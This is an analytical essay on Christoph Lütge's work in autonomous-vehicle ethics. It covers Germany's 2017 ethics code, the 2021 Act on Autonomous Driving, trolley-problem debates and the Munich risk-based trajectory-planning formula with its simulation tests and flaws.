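# Christoph Lütge and the ethics of risk in autonomous driving

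## Lütge's part in the German rules for autonomous driving

Christoph Lütge is a German philosopher and business ethicist who works on the moral rules for autonomous vehicles, which perform the whole driving task themselves, at least within a defined area. In 2010 he became the first holder of the Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He sat on the federal commission that wrote Germany's ethics code for automated driving in 2017, and he directs TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). There he and the automotive engineer Markus Lienkamp led ANDRE ("AutoNomous DRiving Ethics"), a completed project on building ethical considerations into driving software.

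Before turning to autonomous driving, Lütge studied how competition promotes responsible behaviour in companies. According to a 2019 profile in Porsche's engineering magazine, his interest in driving began in 2016, when he first rode in a highly automated car on the motorway from Munich to Ingolstadt. The driver had ten seconds to take over after a warning signal, and Lütge wondered what the on-board computer would do if the driver did not. Facebook funded the new institute with 6.5 million euros, according to the profile. Lütge said the money came without conditions.

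### Trolleys and trajectories

Much of the argument about autonomous vehicles borrows from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which one must choose between letting several people die and causing one person's death. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair retraces its history in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023). In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, later replaced the driver with a bystander at the switch. She compared that bystander with someone who could stop the trolley by pushing a fat man off a bridge. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

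Foot and Thomson more or less took the right answer in each tram case as given and tried to explain why the answers differed. When a car with failed brakes replaces the tram, the question becomes whom the software should hit. Kirchmair thinks people take that step too lightly, and he seems right, since the original debate assumed the verdicts that a programmer would hope to get from it.

German criminal lawyers had their own version of the trolley problem. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. Welzel asked whether the official was culpable. Answering that means judging one person after the event, whereas anyone who writes rules for vehicle software decides beforehand, for a whole fleet and for people who are not yet known.

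Most of the software's decisions do not resemble trolley cases. Trajectory planning repeatedly chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds from many candidates. When the vehicle overtakes a cyclist, each extra bit of room for the cyclist brings it closer to the oncoming lane, while dropping back may surprise the driver behind. Nearly always nobody gets hurt, but the planner has still divided a small amount of danger among several people. In an interview with the engineering company dSPACE, Lütge described ANDRE's work in these terms, using the example of how much distance a truck should keep from other vehicles or cyclists. He added that drivers in Delhi keep much smaller distances than drivers in Germany, which could affect the programming.

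### The ethics code of 2017

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a committee of fourteen, wrote the 20 rules of the German ethics code. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lists its members. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, and the other members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, a consumer advocate, the president of the automobile club, and one executive each from Daimler and Volkswagen. They first met in September 2016 and published the rules in June 2017. Five working groups prepared the material. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf chaired the one on unavoidable harm, and Lütge chaired none of them. The rules are therefore a joint product, and it would be wrong to credit Lütge with any particular sentence, but the reasons he gave in public can be attributed to him personally.

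Under rule 2, licensing autonomous vehicles is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a "positive balance of risks". Technically unavoidable residual risks are no obstacle as long as that balance holds (rule 3). In the TUM interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, given when the code came out, Lütge likewise said that automated driving is acceptable only if it causes less damage than a human driver. The Porsche profile gives a weaker condition than rule 2, requiring only that the vehicles be at least as good as a human driver.

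However, a positive balance concerns only the total. A fleet could halve the number of deaths and still satisfy rule 2, even if cyclists made up a larger share of the remaining deaths. The code comes closest to addressing this in rule 5, which says that vehicles should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, chiefly pedestrians and cyclists.

For accidents that no precaution can prevent, rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew that even this rule could go wrong, because damage to property might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or a blackout across a large city. It adopted the rule anyway because it preferred a workable rule that reduces harm in most cases to a perfect one that engineers cannot yet build. It was much less confident about choices between one human life and another. Rule 8 states that nobody can standardise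 such decisions, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

Rule 9 is the difficult one. It strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. But it allows that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable". It also prohibits people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who had no part in it.

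The commission bans offsetting victims but allows programming that reduces their number. Its justification starts from a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground, because doing so would turn innocent passengers into mere instruments. The commission argues that software written in advance is different because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. If the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, even that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom no one could have identified in advance.

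Because of the words "in equal measure", the permission in rule 9 seems to depend on how the software distributes risk, which the rule does not specify. A pedestrian and the occupant of a heavy car start from very different risks, and a program that minimises total injuries may help one of them a lot and the other hardly at all. Vaccination is a simpler case because the commission can treat everyone as facing much the same risk.

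The commission also limited what it had allowed. It refused to conclude that one person may be sacrificed to save several, and it classed any killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, without exception. A few lines later, however, it found it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people when several lives are already in imminent danger. It admitted that it had reached no consensus on this point and asked for further studies. Kirchmair finds the passage confusing, and it is, though the members were open about where they disagreed.

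Lütge gave a simpler account in an interview with TUM. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he answered that human dignity is inviolable and that nobody may program a vehicle to hit the man with the walking frame when in doubt. The interviewer objected that most drivers would probably do just that. Lütge replied that a driver is a person with a moral framework and the capacity to choose, while the commission was dealing with a system that somebody sets up beforehand for future situations. He said that after much debate the commission concluded that reducing the number of casualties can be justified. Like the report, he distinguished general programming, which does not classify victims in advance, from the case of the hijacked plane, whose passengers are real people we can identify. He also thought that comparing the number of victims was not enough, because a car that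 can merely graze several people should not fatally injure one person instead.

That last remark brings in the severity of harm, which makes it close to the idea of risk that his Munich colleagues later put into software. It also fits the dSPACE interview, where he called ethics "risk management on multiple fronts" and said it is not a matter of complying with principles at all costs. But the ban on personal features looks like such a principle, and Lütge never suggests in these interviews that it could be traded off against anything. His view is perhaps better described as weighing risks within a few fixed limits.

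According to the report, nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others merely because they are using a car, so self-protection does not automatically come second. Lütge gave the example of a car on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop, with a child suddenly ahead. He said that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver and that the only option is to brake as effectively as possible. This is consistent with the last sentence of rule 9, under which those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved, if hitting the child after full braking counts as failing to save her and only deliberately swerving into someone counts as a sacrifice. Someone who thinks the occupants should bear the danger because they brought it onto the road will not be fully satisfied by that distinction.

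Lütge wanted a neutral body to fill in the details by keeping a catalogue of scenarios with generally accepted standards, and suggested that it could test vehicles before they reach the market. Safety was not the only value in the code, and he also insisted that people must be able to switch automated control off, even though engineers had told the commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene.

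### The 2021 Act and what it leaves open

Four years later the legislature turned part of this into law. The Act on Autonomous Driving of July 2021, which amended the Road Traffic Act, covers vehicles that can drive without a person at the controls within a specified operating area. A human technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres from outside it.

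For unavoidable accidents, section 1e as passed in 2021 requires an accident-avoidance system with three properties:

- It avoids and reduces harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable and the alternatives affect different legal interests, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If every alternative endangers human life, it does not weight people further on the basis of personal characteristics.

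Kirchmair compares these provisions with the code and finds that they include rules 2 and 7 but only part of rule 9. The Act contains neither a general ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to protect as many people as possible.

Lütge was among the first to criticize the law's gaps. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) call the law a "proof of concept", a cautious first step for designated areas and a small number of mostly corporate and public operators. All three worked at Lütge's chair, so this is partly a commission member comparing the statute with his own commission's code. Their main objection is that the Act never defines "personal characteristics". Age and gender clearly qualify, but suppose a vehicle must hit either a jaywalker or a pedestrian who is obeying the law. They call it questionable whether obeying the law at that moment is a personal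 characteristic, like ethnicity or body size, and don't resolve the issue. The answer matters for the planning algorithm that came out of ANDRE, which gives somewhat less weight to the risk to road users who created the danger. If having caused the danger counts as a personal characteristic, that weighting becomes hard to defend wherever section 1e applies.

The Act also leaves unclear whether the number of potential victims may count. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the Act follows a Kantian line, which forbids adding up lives, since both the commission and the Constitutional Court rejected offsetting in dilemmas. They still want the legislature to say so clearly. They do not want manufacturers to decide the question, because companies "lack the moral legitimacy" to derive answers from fundamental norms where ethics gives no unambiguous answer.

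They assert this point about legitimacy more than they argue for it, but the worry behind it is sound. A manufacturer cannot leave the question open the way a statute can, because its planner will pick some trajectory in every situation. Whatever quantity the planner minimises implies a view about numbers, even if nobody at the company ever discussed it.

Kirchmair reaches the same conclusion about companies through a different argument. He argues that the law has to decide because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life. He considers the legal options for a car that is heading towards five people and could swerve and kill one person instead. If the law bans swerving, the state lets the larger group die. If the law requires swerving, the state is responsible for the death of the smaller group. Choosing at random would kill more people over time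 than always protecting the larger group. Leaving the matter unregulated, as the Act does, lets private actors decide.

Lütge and his co-authors read an unwritten ban on offsetting into the Act, but Kirchmair sees a plain omission and thinks the duty to protect life may well be a reason to protect the larger group. He gives two reasons for treating traffic differently from the hijacked plane. First, all road users face a similar danger, so they could agree in advance on a rule that favours the larger group without knowing which group they will end up in. Second, a crash algorithm compares the chances of avoiding harm, so it usually offsets probabilities and almost never chooses certain deaths.

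The disagreement is smaller than it looks, at least inside Germany. Kirchmair accepts that most German legal scholars read the constitution's dignity clause as a strict prohibition on offsetting lives, and a German court would presumably interpret the Act in that light. His argument mainly concerns the rest of Europe, where that clause does not apply. Even there, he concedes that Article 2 neither prohibits nor prescribes programming that saves the greater number, and that only a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights would bring clarity. His more practical complaint also applies in Germany. A general instruction to reduce harm is compatible with many different programs, and a law meant to govern software will eventually have to include numbers.

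A German decree of June 2022 closed one gap in the earlier rules by providing that a vehicle must not rank the protection of people outside it below that of its occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responds to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. An EU regulation of August 2022 contains a similar provision, repeats the ban on personal characteristics, and adds that accident avoidance should take the vulnerability of road users into account. Both texts leave the other gaps open, including how to treat groups of different sizes.

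According to Kizilirmak's *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026), the 2021 Act was still the basis for autonomous vehicles in Germany in September 2026. An operator needs an approved vehicle, an approved operating area, registration for road use and a passenger transport permit, and most German projects were still trials or pilots. The Bundestag passed further changes to the Road Traffic Act in March 2026, and the federal government had listed support for autonomous driving among the aims of its bill. In 2022 Kriebitz and colleagues called the unresolved accident cases "not urgent" because so few vehicles would run in so few places. That view will be harder to defend if Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, keeps to the plan it announced in September 2026 for test drives in Munich and a commercial service there towards the end of 2027.

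### Who did what in ANDRE

While the lawyers argued about section 1e, the ANDRE project examined whether ethical behaviour could become part of an autonomous vehicle's path planning. The project page, IEAI's *ANDRE*, lists Lienkamp and Lütge as principal investigators. Maximilian Geißlinger, from engineering, and Franziska Poszler, from the social sciences, worked under them. This pairing follows a model Lütge had described in the Porsche profile, in which each team has one person from a technical field and one from the humanities, law or social sciences. The team planned to translate ethical theories into planning software and test it in driving scenarios on a simulator connected to real control hardware.

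Lütge is a co-author of the project's 2021 paper, which argues for replacing trolley dilemmas with an ethics of risk. He helped conceive the project and revised the text. Geißlinger, Poszler and Lienkamp wrote the 2023 paper, which presents the planning algorithm and its simulation tests. Lütge is not an author of that paper, but his institute funded the work.

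## The argument for replacing trolley dilemmas with an ethics of risk

*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler, Lütge and colleagues, 2021) argues that the ethics of driving is mainly about distributing risk, and it proposes a formula for doing so. Lütge and his co-authors wanted moral rules that a trajectory planner could apply at every moment of a journey, and they thought the trolley problem was a poor source of such rules. The case for thinking in terms of risk is much stronger than the case for the formula.

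### Where the analogy fails

They find three faults in the comparison with trolleys. The deaths in a trolley case are certain, whereas driving software works with estimates at every step. The trolley has two tracks, but a vehicle can take a continuous range of paths and speeds. The trolley case also usually leaves out how the danger arose, so nobody can consider who was responsible for it.

Others had made these points before. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, had already identified three ways the analogy fails. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gave an example of the uncertainty. The software might calculate a 90% probability that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk, a 70% probability that she will run into the road, and a 98% probability that the blind spot is clear. Whether to change lanes depends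 on all these figures and on how bad each possible collision would be. Goodall also worried that critics could dismiss the whole ethics of driving just by pointing out that trolley cases hardly ever happen.

In the main example in the 2021 paper, an autonomous vehicle is driving between a cyclist and a truck, and there is no emergency. Moving towards the truck puts the vehicle's occupants at more risk, because the lighter car would come off worse in a collision, while moving towards the cyclist puts the cyclist at more risk. Geisslinger and colleagues take this case from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), which turned the trolley problem into a statistical thought experiment. On this view, the software affects who is more likely to die rather than choosing who dies.

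The bull bar in that title is a metal frame on the front of a car that makes collisions worse for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues write that the European Union banned bull bars for this reason, and that regulating a planner's decisions is much harder than banning hardware.

Goodall describes a 2014 Google patent on lane position in which a vehicle with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who never agreed to this. Geisslinger and colleagues read the same patent as a way of minimising the vehicle's own risk. Both readings fit the manoeuvre, so an observer could not tell whether the vehicle was reducing total harm or protecting its occupants.

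### Rules, welfare, virtue and risk

Geisslinger and colleagues choose an ethical theory by asking whether it represents real traffic, whether engineers can program it, whether it covers every situation, whether society would accept it, and whether people can understand the resulting decisions afterwards.

Deontology judges actions by duties or rules instead of their results. Ranked rules are easy to program and explain, but they ignore probabilities, and programmers would need to write a rule in advance for every unusual case. In Goodall's example, a vehicle programmed never to hit other vehicles might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, even though braking would have led to a slow and much milder one.

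Utilitarianism, which requires the planner to maximise overall welfare, covers more situations, and laypeople tend to favour it in trolley cases. Lütge and his co-authors object that it permits sacrificing one person for the benefit of others. Virtue ethics starts from good character, which for software would mean learning good driving from examples. Nobody could then properly explain the vehicle's decisions, and software that copies human drivers learns common behaviour, which may not be right.

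An ethics of risk concerns which risks may be imposed on whom when outcomes are uncertain. It takes probabilities into account, applies in every situation and leaves a calculation that accident investigators can check. These are real advantages, but the comparison is a little unfair to the other theories, because the ethics of risk is not separate from them. One of its main principles, the Bayes principle, is to minimise total risk, which Lütge and his co-authors say corresponds to a utilitarian demand. Their objection to utilitarianism therefore also applies to part of their own proposal.

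### From principles to a formula

For each person and each candidate trajectory *u*, the planner calculates

R = p(u) × H(u)

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noisy sensors, mistaken classifications, unpredictable road users and hidden areas behind obstacles all feed into p. The estimate of H relies on what a vehicle can actually observe: the type of road user, the approximate mass, the difference in speed and the angle of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues refuse to put a price on life. They also avoid measures based on healthy life expectancy, which would favour the young and so conflict with the German ethics code.

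They concede that we cannot weigh a lifelong disability against a death, but think the difficulty does not matter for their purposes because no vehicle can predict such differences. They dismiss it too quickly, because once a death counts as 1 and some injury as 0.2, anyone who adds up the numbers treats five such injuries as equal to one death.

Each trajectory then receives three costs:

- **Bayes:** B = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ, the total risk to everyone.
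- **Equality:** E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users, which is zero if everyone runs the same risk.
- **Maximin:** M = the largest of H₁, …, Hₙ, the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.

The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest combined cost:

J = (w₁B + w₂E + w₃M) × γᵗ

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each principle counts. The factor γ is at most 1 and reduces risks further in the future, since a vehicle can usually avoid a danger five seconds away but may not have time to avoid a danger half a second away.

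The authors combine three principles because the Bayes principle ignores who bears the risk, and they use thought experiments to show that the other two go wrong on their own. The table gives the costs for these cases and for the trolley cases below. The paper does not specify the size of the group, so the costs are calculated for ten people.

| Case | Option | Bayes | Equality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
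| Two people | Both certainly die | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | One has a 1% chance of harm 0.01, the other is safe | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| One person and a group of ten | The one has a 1% chance of harm 1, the group is safe | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| | All eleven certainly suffer harm 0.99 | 10.89 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Trolley | One person dies | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| | Five people die | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Trolley with injuries | One person dies | 1 | 5 | 1 |
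| | Five people suffer harm 0.2 each | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

A planner that followed only the equality principle would kill both people in the first case, because two certain deaths are equal and a tiny chance of a scratch for only one person is not. A planner that followed only maximin would severely harm all eleven people in the second case, because 0.99 is less than 1 and maximin ignores the 1% probability.

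Adding the Bayes cost fixes both problems under almost any sensible weights. In the group case, if the maximin weight is zero, the combined formula gives the wrong result only when the equality weight is more than about 109 times the Bayes weight. If the equality weight is zero, it does so only when the maximin weight is more than 1,088 times the Bayes weight. The maximin cost also ignores probability, which matters more in daily traffic. Passing a cyclist with one metre of space has the same maximin cost as passing with two metres at the same speed and angle. Only the Bayes and equality costs can make the planner leave more room.

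### The trolley case, worked out

Some researchers insist that manufacturers must be able to say what their vehicles would do in a trolley case, so Geisslinger and colleagues apply their formula to one. They do not distinguish between killing someone and letting people die, because a planner computes every trajectory from scratch and has no preset track to follow. In their example, they treat every collision as certain and count every death as 1.

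The total risk is 1 if the vehicle hits the single person and 5 if it hits the group. Equality gives 5 for both options, since each involves five pairs of people with unequal risks, and maximin gives 1 for both. The single person therefore dies under any Bayes weight above zero. With a Bayes weight of zero, the authors say, only a random generator could decide.

In their variant, the five people would each suffer harm of only 0.2. Total risk is then 1 either way, and the result reverses, with both equality and maximin favouring hitting the five. This matches Lütge's remark to TUM about grazing several people instead of fatally injuring one.

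However, the tie under the equality principle depends on whose risks are included. The paper's definition includes the risk to the vehicle itself, which is zero here. With the vehicle included, killing the one person creates six unequal pairs and killing the five creates ten, so the equality costs are 6 and 10. The equality principle then also favours killing the one, and a designer who set the Bayes weight to zero to avoid counting lives would still be counting them. Including ten bystanders at a bus stop, who are in no danger, would widen the gap to 16 against 60.

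Including the vehicle's own risk can change what the vehicle does. Suppose that all three weights are 1 and that each of the five would suffer harm of 0.6. Without the vehicle's own risk, hitting the five costs 6.6 and killing the one costs 7, so the vehicle hits the five. When that risk is included, the costs are 9.6 and 8, so the vehicle kills the one, although nobody's danger has changed. An equality cost that adds up differences over pairs needs a careful rule about whom to include, and the paper doesn't provide one.

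Geisslinger and colleagues note that killing one person to save five agrees with human intuition. It is less clear whether it agrees with the German ethics code, which forbids offsetting victims. They rely on the commission's view that programming to reduce the number of victims does not violate human dignity if it rests on a forecast of probabilities and the victims' identities are not yet determined. Their formula fits that description well in ordinary traffic.

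In the trolley case the probabilities are all 1, and six particular people are in front of the vehicle. The authors could reply that the programmers chose the weights long beforehand, without knowing who the victims would be, which is how the commission justified general programming. That reply works only if the victims need to be unknown when the programmers write the software, but not when the vehicle acts. Since the commission was divided over such cases, its code does not clearly support the formula's answer.

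The 2021 formula conflicts more clearly with the last sentence of rule 9, which protects people who had no part in creating the danger. The formula ignores responsibility, although its authors find it reasonable to assign more risk to a pedestrian who crosses on a red light. Under the formula, one person waiting on the pavement could die to save five who ignored the signal. The Munich group's later algorithm includes a responsibility principle.

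### Keeling's objections and the missing weights

The maximin cost has a predecessor in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Leben. Leben proposed that the vehicle should estimate every person's probability of survival under each possible action, then take the action that self-interested people would agree to if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. He borrows this test from the political philosopher John Rawls and, like Rawls, assumes that such people would use maximin, so the vehicle chooses the action whose lowest survival probability is highest.

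*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2017) rejects this answer and sets three challenges for any ethical vehicle. One is that Leben considers only survival, which makes it hard to compare a high chance of minor harm with a tiny chance of major harm. Another is that maximin gives too much weight to whoever is worst off, as the group case in the table illustrates.

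Geisslinger and colleagues say that they meet the challenge about survival by estimating probability and harm separately, but they meet it only in part, because they then multiply the two. A 50% chance of harm 0.02 and a 1% chance of harm 1 both give a risk of 0.01, so the Bayes and equality costs cannot distinguish them. Only the maximin cost can, and it is the part of the formula most open to the complaint about the worst off.

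They also state that all of Keeling's challenges "can be successfully overcome" with appropriate weights, but they never give any, so nobody can test the claim yet. The calculation above makes it easy to believe for the group case, but a real planner needs one set of weights that works in all situations. It must also balance these costs against ordinary aims such as smooth acceleration, which is why they say they cannot settle the weights separately.

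The paper also leaves open who would choose them. An old couple might be willing to sacrifice themselves, while a father might never accept a car that could sacrifice him. The formula allows for personal settings as well as a single compulsory one. The authors hope to combine the two eventually, using surveys of people's moral intuitions alongside legal and ethical principles.

Keeling (2019) thinks trolley cases remain relevant when the discussion turns to risk, and defends them in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* against several critics, including the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Himmelreich had argued that a vehicle slow enough to make a meaningful choice will rarely face a dilemma, and that one fast enough to face a dilemma will probably lack the control to choose. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument and replies that idealised cases can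 be useful even if they never happen. We can learn a lot about real gases from the ideal gas law, for example, although no gas is ideal. Trolley cases similarly help to identify what matters morally, which an engineer has to know before calculating its expected value.

In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An autonomous vehicle could brake and let the motorcyclist kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. Keeling takes braking to be permissible. If so, minimising harm can't be all that matters, and the difference between killing and letting die may matter too.

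The Munich formula would also brake, but only because it calculates the risk of collisions with the vehicle itself and treats every other danger to road users as a fixed amount that the vehicle cannot influence. The pedestrians' deaths would therefore not affect the choice. This builds in something like a distinction between killing and letting die, though no one has argued for including it.

Keeling seems right that trolley cases can test principles, and Geisslinger and colleagues use similar cases themselves. Their arguments against equality and maximin rely on choices between two options with stipulated outcomes or probabilities. Goodall wanted to move away from trolley problems but still kept them to test strategies. He pointed out that a vehicle which always maximised safety would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which many people would find unfair. Keeling accepts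 that vehicles cannot follow algorithms like Leben's, partly because they won't have information about how many people a collision would involve. So the two sides largely agree that trolley cases can test principles but should not be instructions for software.

### Dilemmas and the case for braking

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair go further in defending dilemmas in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they argue that "we the people have to decide" whom vehicles save and whom they kill. They know that real outcomes are uncertain but treat the exact chances as separate from the moral issue, which they think simple cases show more clearly.

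They compare public preferences with established moral theories and use human rights to break ties. For instance, both the surveys and the theories are divided on whether to favour the young, so they apply the human right to equality and conclude that age should not count. They think their most important finding may be that most people want to protect the larger group.

Hölzer is a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology and works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz. He likes much of the book but thinks it lacks an engineer's perspective. Lawmakers have to know in advance how much probabilities count and how to weigh injuries of different severity, and the book sets both questions aside. Its later advice to regulators is that "probabilities matter", but it doesn't explain how to account for them. The Munich formula, whatever its faults, is meant to fill these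 gaps.

Hölzer also doubts the evidence for the book's main finding. Paulo and Kirchmair cite a survey in which 81.6% of people still preferred to save more lives when they could also choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary material and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% choosing to save more lives. If he is right, the book loses one of its main empirical supports.

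Hölzer proposes that vehicles brake by default rather than swerve. He cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems that allows evasive manoeuvres only if they are at least as safe as braking for occupants and other road users, do not cause a collision with anyone in the vehicle's new path, and do not force another vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably. Software can rarely establish that a swerve meets all three conditions if it cannot predict how others will react or what will happen if the vehicle leaves the road.

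Hölzer's job is relevant here because a manufacturer would presumably welcome such a simple rule, but the argument from uncertainty is good. It is also consistent with Lütge's answer about the child on the cliff road.

Still, braking in a straight line is not always the least risky response to a trolley case. Geisslinger and colleagues had already answered the argument that it is, noting that this no longer holds when the obstacles are at different distances. More importantly, a braking rule does not help the vehicle between the cyclist and the truck, where there is no emergency and the planner still has to choose a position in the lane. Hölzer himself warns that a system with fewer crashes overall could shift danger from occupants to vulnerable road users, so his proposal needs something like an ethics of risk for driving outside emergencies.

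Vehicles built only to avoid crashes have no way to choose when every trajectory is likely to cause casualties, as Bonnefon and colleagues point out. Braking by default would resolve this, but it would leave the danger with whoever happens to be straight ahead. Paulo and Kirchmair are right that this is a choice for which somebody must be accountable.

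## Simulation tests of the Munich planning algorithm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the 2021 formula into working software. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2023. Their planner keeps the Bayes, equality and maximin principles and adds responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the planner in more detail and repeats the tests with different weights. One of its examiners was Derek Leben, who had proposed the maximin algorithm that Keeling criticized.

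### Choosing a trajectory

The planner goes through four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining sideways movements with changes of speed, and calculates every road user's risk under each candidate.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity, checking whether the vehicle could physically drive them, whether they lead to a collision and whether they exceed the maximum acceptable risk.
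3. It takes the candidates in the highest level that isn't empty and calculates their costs.
4. It executes the cheapest one for a single time step and then starts again.

To estimate the probability of a collision, the algorithm uses a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around the most likely path. The probability is roughly the share of that spread that the vehicle's own outline would cover. The calculation leaves out errors in detecting or locating other road users. The spread also extends beyond the edge of the road, where a car is unlikely to go, so Geisslinger thinks the model underestimates the chance of a collision on the road.

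The costs differ from those in the 2021 formula. The Bayes cost is the average risk instead of the sum, and the equality cost is the average difference between pairs, so neither grows just because more people are nearby. Averaging does not settle whom to include in the comparison. The planner no longer discounts later risks and takes the highest risk along the trajectory. It also raises the maximin cost to a power of at least 1 to shrink it, since it would otherwise be much larger than the costs that include small probabilities.

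For valid trajectories, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress. If there are no valid trajectories, it considers only risk. So in normal driving, a faster journey can outweigh some extra danger to a cyclist, and how much depends on the weight of risk relative to speed. Geisslinger chose that weight by experiment and kept it fixed in all his tests. Setting it is as much an ethical choice as setting the weights of the principles, but it gets far less attention.

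### The harm model

The severity of a collision depends mainly on how abruptly it changes a person's speed. For party A in a collision with party B, the planner calculates

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) hits a 90 kg cyclist who is riding in the same direction at 5 m/s. The angle is zero, so the square root is just the difference in speed, 8.9 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,590 of that, about 8.4 m/s, and the car's by 90/1,590, about 0.5 m/s.

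A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, converts the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash data, separately for people with and without a vehicle body around them. The same change in speed therefore counts as more harm for a cyclist than for a driver. The last constant depends on where the impact occurs. In the raw data, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than crashes on the passenger's side because there is always someone in the driver's seat. The researchers made the two sides symmetrical so that the planner would not treat passengers as less important.

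H is the probability that a collision causes at least a serious injury, meaning grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale used in accident research. A harm of 0.2 in the 2021 examples should therefore be read as a one-in-five chance of serious injury, and a harm of 1 as a certain serious injury, which may or may not be fatal. The planner thus treats a death and a serious injury that the victim survives as equal, which many people would reject.

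### The maximum acceptable risk

An autonomous vehicle that accepted no risk would never move, so the planner has a threshold for acceptable risk, which it may exceed only if every available trajectory does. Geisslinger gives the example of a vehicle behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a threshold, the penalty for driving slowly eventually outweighs the risk, and the vehicle overtakes. With a threshold of one in ten million, the overtaking trajectories become invalid and the vehicle stays behind the scooter, although nobody has programmed a rule about overtaking or safe distances.

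The example depends on the vehicle planning far enough ahead. When Geisslinger shortened the planning horizon from two seconds to one, the planner could no longer assess the overtaking manoeuvre properly and could drive into dangers it had not predicted. Two seconds also seems short for overtaking on a country road.

The threshold of one in ten million served only for the demonstration. The 2022 paper leaves the number to public debate, which is reasonable because the threshold affects everyone on the road, not just passengers. In *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making*, Geisslinger, Trauth, Kaljavesi and colleagues (2023) made a first attempt to derive an acceptable level by comparing autonomous vehicles with other means of transport.

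### Responsibility

The responsibility principle reduces the weight of a person's risk by a share r, which is at least 0 and less than 1. There are three grounds for assigning such a share.

The first ground for responsibility is breaking traffic rules. The software calculates the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist would have to break a rule to get there and is responsible for that collision. Another ground is the danger a vehicle brings into traffic, so motorised road users always carry a small share of responsibility that depends on their mass, however well they drive. The last is what each party could do to avoid the collision. In a rear-end crash, for example, the driver behind is responsible.

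These judgements will sometimes be unfair. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker. Geisslinger adds that a driver who swerves to avoid a car the autonomous vehicle cannot see will look responsible for the danger.

The formula in the 2022 preprint also contains a mistake. The Bayes cost divides everyone's risk by the number of road users, but the responsibility discount does not. With five road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.2. If one of them has a responsibility share of 0.3, the discount lowers that weight to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and putting that person in more danger would reduce the sum of these two terms. This happens whenever the share exceeds one divided by the number of road users, and it contradicts the paper's stated aim of never increasing a responsible person's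 risk without any benefit.

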